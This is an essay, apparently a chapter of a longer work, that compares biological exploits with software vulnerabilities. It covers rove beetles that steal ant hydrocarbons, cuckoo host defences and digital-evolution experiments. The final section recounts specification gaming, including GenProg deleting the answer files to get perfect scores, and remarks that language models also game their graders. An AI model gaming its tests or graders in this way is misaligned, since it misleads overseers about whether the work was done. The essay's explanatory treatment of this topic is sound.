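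To find out where the beetles' hydrocarbons come from, the team measured their carbon isotopes. Carbon has a common form and a slightly heavier one, and the ratio of the two in an animal's compounds depends partly on what the animal eats. If a beetle and an ant from one nest carry the same compound with different ratios, each must have made its own. In *Platyusa*, the ratios in three hydrocarbons differed from the ants' by about five parts per thousand. In *Sceptobius*, the ratios in five hydrocarbons overlapped with the ants', which suggests a common source, presumably the ants, since they outnumber the beetles in a nest by a hundred or a thousand to one.

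Further tests confirmed that *Platyusa* makes its own hydrocarbons. Beetles reared without ants, on dead fruit flies, still developed much the same blend. When the researchers suppressed the gene for the enzyme that completes hydrocarbon production, the total amount on the beetles' bodies fell.

The team then paired single beetles with single ants in dark arenas and tracked them for 24 hours. *Platyusa* spent less than 5% of the time in contact with the ant, about as little as *Dalotia*, a rove beetle that does not live with ants. When an ant did come close, *Platyusa* offered it a secretion from the tip of its abdomen. Hölldobler and Kwapich describe the same manoeuvre in *Dinarda dentata*. The beetle lifts its abdomen to the ant's mouth, the ant licks it and calms down, and the beetle slips away. Naragon and colleagues did not test whether *Platyusa*'s approximate blend deceives the ants,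 so it is unknown how much the beetle relies on the blend and how much on the secretion.

*Sceptobius* spent over 30% of the time in contact with the ant. It climbs onto the ant, grips the ant's antennae in its jaws, and scrapes its feet over the ant's body and then over its own. To test whether this grooming transfers hydrocarbons, the researchers coated ants with hydrocarbons containing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. After a day, a significant amount had reached *Sceptobius* and almost none had reached *Platyusa* or *Dalotia*.

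*Sceptobius* still has intact genes for making hydrocarbons. It uses them as a larva and pupa in the soil outside the nest, and briefly as a new adult. The new adult's coat contains 31 compounds, compared with 73 on a beetle that has settled in the nest. The genes then switch off, with the activity of the one for the final enzyme dropping to about 30% of its peak within three days and later to almost nothing. The beetle therefore stops making its own blend at about the time it starts taking the ants'.

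Naragon and colleagues also tested what happens when foreign hydrocarbons contaminate the beetle's disguise. *Sceptobius* will groom *Platyusa* as well as ants, so the team shut each *Sceptobius* in a vial with seven or eight *Platyusa* for two hours, and kept control beetles in empty vials. Each beetle then spent five minutes with three ants from its own colony. The ants repeatedly attacked the contaminated beetles. Because the contamination came from another species, the experiment does not directly show that ants would attack a *Sceptobius* that kept making its own hydrocarbons. But the team calculated that adding a new adult's hydrocarbon blend to a settled beetle's would shift it about as far from the ants' blend as the *Platyusa* contamination did.

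### Why *Sceptobius* cannot go back

Hydrocarbons also keep an insect from drying out, so the beetle cannot survive long without ants. Isolated *Sceptobius* died within 12 to 72 hours, with hardly any hydrocarbons left on their bodies, while those kept with ants in the same conditions survived for a long time. The isolated beetles did not start making hydrocarbons again, even though their lives depended on it.

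Experiments with *Dalotia* show how much the coat matters. In dry air, half of the normal beetles died within about 28 hours, but when the team suppressed their hydrocarbon production, half died within about five. A little hydrocarbon from ants prolonged the lives of these beetles. Humid air roughly doubled the survival time of isolated *Sceptobius*, which also fits death by drying. But Wagner, Wong and colleagues (2024) report in *Enforced specificity of an animal symbiosis* that isolated beetles still die within about two days in humid air, and allow that they may need something else from ants.

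A mutant *Sceptobius* that kept making its own hydrocarbons as an adult but was still drawn to ants would carry a mixed blend into the nest, and the ants would probably attack it. A mutant that lost its attraction to ants but still shut down its own hydrocarbon production would dry out. Each trait helps the beetle only when the other is present, a relationship that geneticists call sign epistasis when it holds between mutations. To return to living without ants, a lineage would have to lose both traits at nearly the same time, which is very unlikely. *Platyusa*, by contrast, makes its own waterproofing hydrocarbons, so its descendants could lose interest in ants without dying.

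If neither trait works alone, it is puzzling how the pair evolved. Naragon and colleagues suggest a gradual route, with the third beetle, *Liometoxenus newtonarum*, as a model for the intermediate stage. *Liometoxenus* crawls under ants and rubs its back against them, and it appears to make some of its hydrocarbons and take the rest. The ancestors of *Sceptobius* may have begun by making a rough copy of the ants' hydrocarbons, as *Platyusa* does, then taken more and more from the ants, and stopped making their own as adults once they could do without them. Comparing three living species cannot establish what the ancestors of *Sceptobius* did, and the team describes the sequence as hypothetical.

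### The comparison with a stolen credential

*Sceptobius* resembles a thief with a stolen staff badge, because each carries a credential that the system accepts as proof of membership without being a member. The beetle takes whatever blend of hydrocarbons the colony is using, so it does not need to make 73 compounds in the right proportions, and a change in the blend does not shut it out. When Wagner and colleagues moved beetles to a sister species of the host ant, the beetles' hydrocarbons matched the new ants' almost perfectly within a day. *Platyusa* is more like an intruder who carries a crude forgery and distracts the guard.

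Dullien's weird states have no clear equivalent here. A worker that feeds *Sceptobius* does what it would do for any nestmate, and its behaviour doesn't suggest that its nervous system has entered a state outside its normal range. The cash machine that gives money away while following its instructions is a closer parallel.

The comparison also misses that nobody designed the ants' check. Hydrocarbons waterproof insects in general, and ants came to use them for recognition as well, so their role in recognition is an exaptation. An engineer probably wouldn't choose them for this purpose, because they rub off on any animal that touches the ant.

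The comparison with a stolen badge also leaves out how the beetle's body has changed. *Sceptobius* cannot fly, has dense bristles on its feet that probably help it collect hydrocarbons, and has a mechanism that silences its own hydrocarbon production. The beetle saves effort because the ants make the compounds, but Wagner and colleagues write that it may spend over half its adult life grooming.

A thief can also throw the badge away and rob somebody else, but a beetle that leaves its colony may not reach another. Wagner and colleagues let twelve beetles leave a colony and enter a maze with no ants or scent trails. Another colony of the same ant was at the far end, about four metres away by the shortest path. None of the beetles reached it, although they typically wandered well over a hundred metres, and most died within a day. Beetles can change hosts if the new one is close and tolerant.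 In one arena, 250 ants of the sister species killed all 20 of the beetles' original hosts, and every beetle survived and joined the ants that had killed them. Distantly related ants, whose hydrocarbons differ more, killed all the beetles within hours.

If someone steals a badge, the building's owner can introduce a stricter check. The ants would gain little from requiring a closer match to the colony's blend, because *Sceptobius* matches it as well as the workers do, and they would start attacking their own nestmates about as often as beetles. To do better, they would need to use a different cue, and that ability would have to evolve through natural selection. The defences of cuckoos' hosts show in more detail the drawbacks such a change can have.

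### Whose standard the beetle violates

On the selected-effect account of function, the ants' check can fail even though nobody designed it. Its function is to keep strangers out, because colonies that did so kept more of their food and young. The check therefore fails when a worker feeds a *Sceptobius*. The grooming that causes this recognition error is an adaptation in the beetle.

We can call this the victim-relative account of exploits. A trait exploits a victim if it evolved because it made one of the victim's functions fail. On this account, the rove beetle's passing as an ant is an exploit, but the beer bottle that some male beetles court is not. Their courtship fails, but the bottle does not have its shape and colour because they fool beetles.

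Philosophers have defined deception in a similar way. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) defines a deceptive state as one whose function is to cause a misinformative state. *We should move on from signalling-based analyses of biological deception* (Krstić, 2023) counts a state as deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. Neither definition mentions intentions, so both can apply to insects. Krstić adds that a definition based on function also covers deceivers that send no signal, which definitions based on signalling leave out. This helps with *Sceptobius*, which is awkward to describe as sending a false signal because ants made the hydrocarbons on its back.

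Saying that the ant's antennae have made a mistake is also awkward, because they detect the colony's hydrocarbons, which are present. On a reading like Neander's, the antennae have worked correctly, just as the frog's detector does when it responds to a pellet. The victim-relative account is compatible with this if the failure comes one step later, when the worker accepts an insect that eats the colony's young.

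A more serious objection is that the account makes every predator an exploiter. One function of a gazelle's legs is to carry it away from lions. When a lion catches the gazelle, the legs fail at that function, and the lion's strength and speed evolved partly because they caused such failures. If the lion exploits the gazelle in the same sense that the beetle exploits the ant, then "exploit" means no more than "defeat".

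The comparison with software would lose most of its content if we accepted this and called predation exploitation too, although the word itself would then be harmless. A burglar who carries a server out of a building harms its owner, but no security engineer would say that the burglar had exploited a vulnerability in its software.

A better reply adds the condition that the victim must do some of the exploiter's work through its own response. The worker feeds the beetle through the same behaviour that feeds its nestmates, whereas the gazelle's running does nothing for the lion. Some predators still count as exploiters under this condition, which seems correct. They include the sundew whose yellow leaves attract sap-sucking insects and, if Fu and colleagues are right, the spider that lures fireflies. The boundary is not sharp, though. A lion creeping through long grass depends on the gazelle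 staying calm, which could be described as either using the gazelle's response or avoiding it.

The account can also be too broad in another way. Martínez argues in *Deception as cooperation* that functional theories of deception have trouble with signalling that is perfectly cooperative and exploits nobody. The fiddler crab's sand hood raises a similar problem because it triggers a female's response to predators but leads her to a safe burrow. So the account must also require that the victim lose something. *Sceptobius* meets this condition by eating the ants' eggs and larvae, although the loss may be small for a colony of a million workers.

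With both conditions added, I think "exploit" would fairly describe what the beetle does. "Vulnerability" is harder to justify, because a mechanism can fail at its function without being faulty if no better mechanism was practical. A check on hydrocarbons may be about as good as such a check can be, like the spam filter in the CVE Program's rules. But *Sceptobius* has a method that works reliably against this particular check, rather than slipping through now and then, and we don't know whether the ants could have evolved a better check.

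### Who is clever here?

Nobody worked out the beetle's strategy, although the talk of codebreaking suggests that somebody did. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "free-floating rationale" for the reason a trait is useful when nobody, including the animal that has the trait, ever thought of that reason. The rationale for the beetle's behaviour might be that its own hydrocarbons would give it away, so it should stop making them and take the ants' before it dries out.

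Wagner and colleagues' experiments give good reason to think that no beetle reasons like this. *Sceptobius* grooms dead ants, but ignores them once a solvent has stripped off their hydrocarbons. It grooms *Platyusa*, whose hydrocarbons can get it attacked. It also grooms ants whose lineages separated from its host's about 95 to 100 million years ago. The researchers had to obstruct those ants' jaws to observe this, because otherwise the ants killed most of the beetles within half an hour. The beetle identifies ants by much the same proxy that ants use to identify nestmates, and it too can be misled by relying on that proxy.

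If anything found the exploit, it was the beetle's lineage, through mutation and selection. Dennett sees no sharp break between this process and human reasoning. In a reply to commentators, he confirms his view that explaining a trait by adaptation is the same sort of explanation as explaining an action by beliefs and desires. On this view, the beetle's rationale is a real reason that biologists discovered rather than invented.

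von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects to treating selection as an agent, "Mother Nature", who has beliefs as well as desires. The beliefs explain nothing, he argues, because Mother Nature simply does whatever she "desires". A human attacker's beliefs do explain something: if she is wrong about how a program works, her attack fails in a way that her error accounts for. Selection has no picture of the ant to be wrong about.

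Millikan's disagreement with Dennett bears more directly on whether the ant has made an error. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she attributes to him the view that people always have some freedom in interpreting nature's purposes, just as they do in interpreting one another. If that view is right, the claim that the ants' check is "for" excluding beetles is partly a choice of interpretation. Millikan holds that the history of selection settles such questions, and if she is right, the victim-relative account is better supported.

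Even a real rationale may not explain how a trait began. Naragon and colleagues suggest that the shutdown of hydrocarbon production may have spread by chance. Once adult beetles were getting enough hydrocarbons from the ants, a mutation that silenced their own production would have neither harmed nor helped them. In that case, the most ingenious-looking part of the disguise began as the loss of something the beetles no longer needed, not as an adaptation. Selection would preserve the shutdown now, because the ants would probably detect a beetle that resumed production.

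## How birds defend their nests against cuckoos, and why some defences never evolve

Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the owners, called hosts, to raise the chicks. Many host species have evolved defences, which resemble software patches because each one makes a trick that used to fool the host succeed less often. Yet some hosts still accept eggs and chicks that look nothing like their own.

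Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, describes how the common cuckoo gets other birds to raise its young. The female comes to a nest in the late afternoon, removes one egg, lays one of her own and leaves, all in less than ten seconds. Her egg hatches before the others. The chick, a few hours old and still blind, pushes everything else out of the nest, and the hosts then feed it for about five weeks. On the victim-relative account this is an exploit, much like the rove beetle's, because the parents' care fails at its function of raising their own young and raises the cuckoo's instead.

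### Rejecting eggs and copying them

The simplest defence is to get rid of an egg that looks wrong. Davies and Michael Brooke tested this by putting model cuckoo eggs into reed warblers' nests in the English fens. The warblers rejected eggs unlike their own more often than good copies. They rejected even good copies that appeared before they had started laying, and they were more likely to reject eggs that appeared at dawn or when a stuffed cuckoo sat on the nest. The cuckoo is less likely to trigger these defences because she lays a matching egg quickly, in the afternoon, after the hosts have begun their clutch.

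Species that are unsuitable as cuckoo hosts rarely reject foreign eggs, which suggests that rejection evolved in response to cuckoos rather than from a general dislike of odd objects in the nest. These species either nest in holes that a cuckoo can't enter or feed their chicks on seeds, which don't suit a young cuckoo. Rejection by hosts has also shaped cuckoo eggs. The common cuckoo has separate female lines that specialise in different hosts, and their eggs match best where the hosts are most likely to reject a poor match. Dunnocks lay plain turquoise eggs and reject nothing, and the cuckoos that use them lay pale brown, spotted eggs.

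Biologists call this back-and-forth between cuckoos and their hosts an arms race. Egg mimicry might also have evolved to fool other cuckoos, since a second cuckoo visiting a nest would gain by removing the first one's egg. Davies thinks this pressure is weak in the common cuckoo. Second cuckoos visited only 14% of the reed warbler nests that already held a cuckoo's egg, whereas the warblers rejected eggs that looked unlike their own at 69% of nests. The pressure may matter more in Australia, where one research team found hosts that rejected no odd eggs.

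A host that rejects most foreign eggs can still accept a good enough copy of its own species' egg. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* (Yan, Wang and Liang, 2025) reports a study from a region of north-eastern China where cuckoos lay in a third to two-thirds of this warbler's nests. The warblers rejected 35 of 37 plain budgerigar eggs and 27 of 37 budgerigar eggs with painted spots, but accepted all 30 eggs from other warblers of their own species. They may know what their species' eggs look like without knowing their own, in which case they would rarely reject a cuckoo egg that matched the species' eggs closely enough.

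### Eggs that carry a signature

Hosts can also evolve eggs that are harder for cuckoos to copy. Charles Swynnerton, who studied egg rejection in south-eastern Africa over a century ago, suggested that if every female's eggs looked different from her neighbours', no single foreign egg could match many of them. Biologists now call this individual appearance a signature. According to Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, signatures should work best when eggs differ a lot between females but look alike within each clutch.

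The best-studied signatures belong to the hosts of the cuckoo finch, an African bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests, as cuckoos do, though it isn't one. Its chicks leave the host's young in the nest but usually take so much of the food that those young starve. In southern Zambia its hosts are several species of small grassland warbler. One of them, the tawny-flanked prinia, lays eggs with a blue, white, red or olive-green background and widely varying markings. Cuckoo finch eggs vary too, but less, and cuckoo finch females don't choose prinias whose eggs match their own.

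Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, tested three of these warbler species by replacing one egg in a nest with an egg of the same species from another nest, which is about as good a mimic as a parasite could produce. They counted the foreign egg as accepted if it was still there three days later. They also measured every egg's colour, brightness and pattern as a bird would see them, and combined the measurements into a single score for how different any two eggs looked.

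| Host | Foreign eggs rejected | Average distance between different females' eggs | Smallest distance the host usually detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 63 of 125 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Rattling cisticola | 23 of 37 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Red-faced cisticola | 33 of 59 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Prinias have the most varied eggs but are the worst at telling eggs apart, and red-faced cisticolas are the reverse. In simulations based on these results, prinias rejected 49% of real cuckoo finch eggs and red-faced cisticolas 52%, though the second figure rests on only seven eggs. The two defences seem to work about equally well. None of the 211 breeding records for rattling cisticolas at the site includes a cuckoo finch egg. Spottiswoode and Stevens suspect that this species is a former host that won its arms race.

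A host with one good defence may have little need for another. Caves and colleagues measured 1,942 eggs from 25 African species and found that species with more distinctive eggs from each female tended not to have more consistent eggs within a clutch. If a cuckoo's egg rarely matches a female's eggs, she gains little from laying more uniform ones. But part of the pattern also appears in unparasitised species, so it may partly result from how birds make eggshells.

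All these hosts can mistakenly keep a foreign egg or throw out one of their own. A stricter bird should keep fewer foreign eggs but throw out more of its own. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a host that is good at avoiding both mistakes. Zitting cisticola eggs come in six distinct types, with few intermediates. They are blue or white, with small pale speckles, small dark speckles or large blotches. In egg-swapping trials like the earlier ones, the cisticolas rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own, and accepted 35 of the 38 of the same type. A bird rejected an egg of its own in only one of the 90 trials.

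The team then estimated that zitting cisticolas would accept about 15% of real cuckoo finch eggs and prinias about 35%. The field data can't show that egg types explain this difference, because only one species has eggs that fall so cleanly into types. The team also simulated populations whose eggs varied equally overall but formed either one cluster or two. Having two clusters could lower both kinds of error, which supports the explanation.

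### A forger that cannot mix its colours

Cuckoo finches raised by different hosts mate with one another, yet a daughter still lays eggs that suit the right host. The geneticist Reginald Punnett proposed in 1933 that females of such species inherit egg colour only from their mothers. Female birds carry a chromosome called W, which passes from mother to daughter almost unchanged.

Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host–parasite coevolutionary arms race*, tested this with DNA from 196 cuckoo finches found in 141 nests. Mitochondrial DNA, which also comes only from the mother, divided the birds perfectly by host and egg type. The lines that use prinias had been separate from those that use cisticolas for about 2.3 million years. The team also compared 6,184 stretches of DNA that come from both parents, in 38 unrelated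 birds, and found no such division. So the cuckoo finches are a single interbreeding population, but the genes for mimicking host eggs pass down separate female lines. *Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs* reports the same kind of inheritance in common cuckoos that lay blue eggs.

Inheriting egg colour only from the mother protects good mimicry, because a father raised by a different host can't spoil it. It also prevents cuckoo finches from combining the colours of two maternal lines. Of the cuckoo finches that use prinias, one line lays blue or white eggs and another lays red or white ones. Neither can lay olive-green eggs, which need both the blue and the red pigment. Prinias can, apparently because they inherit egg colour from both parents. Among 121 female prinias, egg colour had no connection with the maternal line. Punnett got olive-green eggs by crossing chickens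 that laid blue eggs with chickens that laid red ones.

Olive-green eggs have recently become more common among the prinias at the Zambian site, but no known cuckoo finch lays them. Spottiswoode and colleagues think the likely reason is the way cuckoo finches inherit mimicry. They can't confirm this yet, because the W chromosome is inherited as a block and the usual methods for tracing a trait to particular genes don't work on it. If they are right, the parasite can't combine existing forms of mimicry the way a human attacker can combine the code of two working exploits.

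### When a defence costs more than it saves

Rejecting eggs is risky even for a bird that is good at it. It may throw out one of its own eggs, which is a recognition error, or break some of its own while removing the right one. Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how common cuckoos are. Let *q* be the share of nests that cuckoos parasitise, *s* the number of young that rejection saves in a parasitised nest, and *e* the number that recognition errors cost in an unparasitised one. Rejection pays on average when

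*qs* > (1 − *q*)*e*,

which is the same as *q* > *e*/(*s* + *e*).

Suppose a host saves three young by rejecting a cuckoo's egg (*s* = 3) but loses an average of 0.2 young to its own mistakes when there is no cuckoo's egg in the nest (*e* = 0.2). The threshold is 0.2/3.2, or 6.25%. If cuckoos lay in fewer than one nest in sixteen, the host raises more young on average by accepting every egg.

Davies gives estimates for reed warblers facing a good copy. A pair has either four eggs of its own or three and a cuckoo's. If it accepts the cuckoo's egg, it raises nothing. If it tries to reject the egg, it picks the wrong one 30% of the time and still raises nothing. The other 70% of the time, it removes the cuckoo's egg but breaks an average of half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5. So *s* is 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75. Davies assumes that a rejecting pair also makes a mistake 30% of the time in a nest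 without a cuckoo's egg, losing an average of 1.2 eggs each time, so *e* is about 0.4. The threshold is therefore 19%.

Cuckoos laid in 22% of the warblers' nests at his fenland sites in 1985, in 9% the next year, and in about 6% across Britain. Most of these rates are below the threshold, and the warblers accepted 97% of the good model eggs. But the calculation depends heavily on the assumed rate of mistakes in nests without cuckoos. If that rate were only 10%, *e* would be 0.12 and the threshold about 6%, and the fenland birds should have been rejecting such eggs.

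The warblers reject more eggs when the danger of parasitism is greater. With a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, they rejected 56% of the good copies of their own eggs. At Wicken Fen, cuckoos parasitised 22% of nests in 1985 and between 2% and 6% a decade later. Over the same period, the warblers went from rejecting unlike eggs at 75% of nests to rejecting them at 25%. Davies reports that this was too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting to the number of cuckoos around.

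Better mimicry also raises the threshold, because the host saves fewer young by trying to reject the mimic and must use a stricter rule, which causes more mistakes. Developers face a similar trade-off when they make an AI system's grader stricter to prevent exploits and it starts to fail honest work.

### Two reasons a hole stays open

Some hosts accept cuckoo eggs that seem easy to tell from their own. According to the evolutionary lag hypothesis, rejecting these eggs would benefit the host, but the defence has not yet arisen or spread. According to the equilibrium hypothesis, rejection would do the host more harm than good, so acceptance is its best option.

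Davies's strongest evidence for lag comes from North America. Brown-headed cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests, spread widely over the last two centuries as people cleared the forests. Grassland birds have lived with cowbirds for a long time, and they reject more eggs than forest birds that met them recently. The old hosts that lose most to cowbirds also tend to reject the most eggs, but new hosts show no such relationship, as one would expect if selection had not had time to act. *Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection* (Croston and Hauber, 2015) counts only about 26 cowbird hosts that reject eggs reliably.

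Other hosts may be at equilibrium. Some have bills too small to remove a cowbird's thick-shelled egg, so they can only accept it or abandon the nest, and a new nest late in the season may produce very few surviving young. Great spotted cuckoos may even punish rejection, as there is experimental evidence that they destroy the nests of magpies that throw their eggs out. This makes rejection less worthwhile, while magpies that accept the egg can still raise some of their own young alongside the cuckoo.

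A defence can also become less useful as it spreads. In a model that Fugo Takasu and colleagues published in 1993, cuckoos become rarer as rejection spreads through the hosts, and *q* falls below the threshold before every host is a rejecter. The population settles into a mix of rejecters and accepters.

Whether the host has anything like a vulnerability depends on which hypothesis is right. Under equilibrium it has none, because a host that rejected eggs more readily would do itself more harm than good, like an overly strict spam filter. Under lag, a better response exists but the host hasn't evolved it yet, which is much closer to an unpatched fault. Davies expects both to occur in nature. The dunnock looks like a case of lag, because cuckoos use it about as often as they use hosts that reject cuckoo eggs, and it should seldom confuse a spotted brown egg with its own plain blue ones.

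### Why hosts that spot the egg still feed the chick

When prinias spot a parasite's mimic egg, they spear it and throw it out, but if the egg hatches, they raise the chick even though it looks nothing like their own. At that stage, Spottiswoode told AFP (*Green eggs and scam*, 2022), "the hosts seem to be completely stupid". Reed warblers likewise raise a cuckoo chick several times their own weight.

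Arnon Lotem offered an explanation in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993). In his account, hosts learn what their eggs look like from their first clutch. If a cuckoo has laid in that clutch, the female learns its egg along with her own and accepts both from then on. She loses her defence, but she is no worse off than a bird that never had one. Learning to recognise chicks in the same way would be far more harmful, because a cuckoo chick empties the nest of the host's own eggs and young. A female whose first brood was a cuckoo would learn to recognise only the cuckoo and would reject her own young in every later season.

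A simplified calculation compares how two females fare in a later season, one that learned from her first brood and one that accepts every chick. Let *q* be the probability that a nest contains a cuckoo. Learning helps only if the first brood was her own and the present chick is a cuckoo, which has a probability of (1 − *q*)*q*. It hurts if the first was a cuckoo and the present brood is her own, which has a probability of *q*(1 − *q*). These probabilities are equal, so the better rule depends on how much she gains or loses each time. When learning hurts, she loses a whole brood, but when it helps, she saves only some weeks of feeding and perhaps the chance of a late second nest, because her own eggs are already gone. On these assumptions, learning is the worse rule however common cuckoos become, whereas egg rejection becomes worthwhile once cuckoos are common enough.

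If this argument is right, learning should be much safer for hosts when the parasite grows up beside their own chicks, because they will usually see both. The parasite's young should then come under pressure to look like the host's. *Vidua* finches do grow up in mixed broods, and their chicks mimic the mouth patterns of their hosts' chicks.

But Lotem's argument rules out only learned recognition of chicks, which leaves other defences possible. *Ejecting chick cheats* points out that the argument does not apply to innate recognition, and that in many host species even first-time breeders often reject parasites. The evidence on this varies by species, as the title of *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* suggests. Some hosts do reject chicks. Naomi Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Rebecca Kilner reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about 40% of the Horsfield's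 bronze-cuckoo chicks in their nests, and large-billed gerygones pull live bronze-cuckoo chicks out of theirs. Some reed warblers desert a cuckoo chick that has needed feeding for longer than a normal brood would. That rule works like a timeout in software, and it doesn't require the bird to know what a cuckoo looks like.

A cuckoo chick that the hosts accept must still get enough food. Reed warblers brought less food to a blackbird or thrush chick than to a cuckoo chick of the same weight. Researchers then played the cuckoo's rapid begging call, which sounds like a whole brood of warblers, from a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush. With the call playing, the warblers brought as much food as they would for a cuckoo.

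### A repair that nobody makes

Unlike a software patch, egg rejection didn't begin with somebody working out that accepting every egg was a fault. Some birds happened to treat odd eggs differently from others, and rejection became more common because birds that kept a cuckoo's egg raised no young of their own from that nest. A new habit of rejecting also isn't tested before birds use it, so if it causes too many mistakes, the birds that have it lose their own eggs.

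A vendor can also send a patch to all its customers on the same day, whereas an inherited defence has to spread from parents to offspring, which can be slow. By Davies's figures for reed warblers, if cuckoos laid in 20% of nests, just above the threshold, an accepting pair would raise an average of 3.2 young and a rejecting pair 3.23, an advantage of about 1%. If offspring simply copied their parents and nothing else changed, rejecters would need roughly 740 generations to go from one bird in a thousand to half the population. The imaginary host with *s* = 3 and *e* = 0.2 would need about 54. A defence that is only slightly beneficial can therefore be missing for a very long time, and an observer could easily mistake this delay for an equilibrium.

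A defence can also outlast its use, because nobody withdraws it. In *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) put blue model eggs into the nests of three Chinese bunting species, which rejected between 89% and 100% of them. Yet common cuckoos laid in fewer than 1% of the nests of two of these species, and the only parasitised nest of the third held the egg of an unidentified species. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the buntings kept the ability from a time when cuckoos used their nests more. A songbird species that people took to Hawaii 150 years ago also still rejects foreign eggs. Egg signatures seem to fade faster than the ability to reject eggs. Village weavers introduced to places without their usual cuckoo evolved less distinctive eggs within 100 to 200 years, perhaps because strong sunlight favours particular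 colours.

### Diversity in nests and in computers

A signature leaves the host's weakness in place, because a prinia will still accept an egg that looks like hers, but an egg that fools her will probably not fool her neighbour. Immune systems use diversity in a similar way. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues describe in *Challenges in cybersecurity* how the body makes billions of white blood cells with randomly generated receptors, so that a parasite can't evolve in advance to avoid them all. People also differ in the molecules that display pieces of a parasite to those cells.

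Computer scientists have borrowed ideas from biological defences. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and others built a system for detecting intruders that learned a computer's normal behaviour and responded to anything unfamiliar, instead of checking a list of known attacks. Just as reed warblers can mistake their own eggs for a cuckoo's, the system could mistake normal behaviour for an attack, and a later version imitated a safeguard in the immune system to reduce these false alarms. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), by Forrest, Anil Somayaji and David Ackley, argued that identical copies of a program are dangerous because one exploit works on all of them. It proposed random changes that would preserve a program's normal behaviour but break attacks that rely on its exact layout.

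Most operating systems now do something like this by loading the parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses. That would hinder the attack on Dullien's chained server because the attacker would first have to find the right address, though the bug would still be there.

Diversity gives less protection when an attacker can inspect the targets before choosing one. Daurian redstarts lay either blue or pink eggs, and common cuckoos lay light blue ones in their nests. *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy* reports that when researchers placed dummy clutches of both colours beside active redstart nests, the cuckoos almost always laid in the blue clutch. Software attackers do something similar when they use one bug to read a program's memory addresses before exploiting another. A computer can choose a new memory layout each time the program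 starts, but a prinia that lays olive-green eggs inherited that colour and can't switch to another if a cuckoo finch ever copies it.

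## Simulated organisms that exploited their experiments

When researchers run evolution inside a computer, they usually want a particular result and can say afterwards whether they got it, whereas nobody intended a prinia's defences to work in any particular way. Selection is as blind in these experiments as in nature. A program copies digital organisms with small random changes, and some organisms leave more descendants than others. In engineering work, the experimenter usually writes a fitness function, a score that determines which organisms reproduce.

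Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of experiments that did not go as planned. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, most of which had circulated only by word of mouth. They picked the stories for being surprising, and researchers whose simulated creatures behaved as intended had none to send, so the collection illustrates what can happen but not how often.

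In some of the stories, the experimenter chose a bad score. In others, the simulator had a fault, and in the rest, the organisms solved the problem properly but in a way nobody expected.

### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1994 the computer artist and researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks that applied forces at their joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but at first he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted to keep moving a little longer.

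A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, and falling turns that energy into speed. The simulator handled this correctly, and the score worked as Sims had specified, but his formula did not require creatures to keep moving, as he wanted them to. He fixed this by first running the simulation with friction and muscles switched off until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tall body had already fallen before its speed counted. Later creatures shuffled, crawled and hopped.

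Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, had more trouble with his repair. He wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so that a tower could no longer score well by standing still.

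Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as well as before. They were long poles with a few large blocks at the top. Each one kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot, the block Krcah was measuring, high into the air. A taller pole still earned a higher score, as a taller tower had.

Sims had scored his own jumpers by the height of their lowest part at each moment. Under that rule, both the tower and the pole would probably have scored poorly, because a toppling pole nearly always has some part near the ground. Krcah wanted the whole body to leave the ground, but his repaired score tracked only one block.

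Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving new versions and favouring those that pass the most tests. Given a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to it and all its competitors. Language models sometimes get high scores from their graders in similar ways.

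Most of these experiments resemble the cash machine that never checks a customer's balance. Each part worked as specified, but the specification left out something the designer cared about.

### Simulators that got the world wrong

Sims's first simulator calculated motion with a simple method that worked well at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors when something moved fast. Swimming creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly. The errors added energy to their motion, and they swam at impossible speeds. Some of the jumping creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that the collision code mishandled, which threw them into the air. After Sims fixed both faults, creatures evolved that moved without violating the laws of physics.

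Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar problem with soft-bodied robots. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Very small creatures evolved that sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator could detect a collision. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor. The team raised the minimum size, changed how the simulator calculated its time steps and increased the damping at the ground.

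One way to tell a bad score from a faulty simulator is to imagine building the creature. A real tower would fall over much as Sims's did, so the problem there was the score. A real swimmer that twitched its small parts would go almost nowhere, so the problem there was the simulator.

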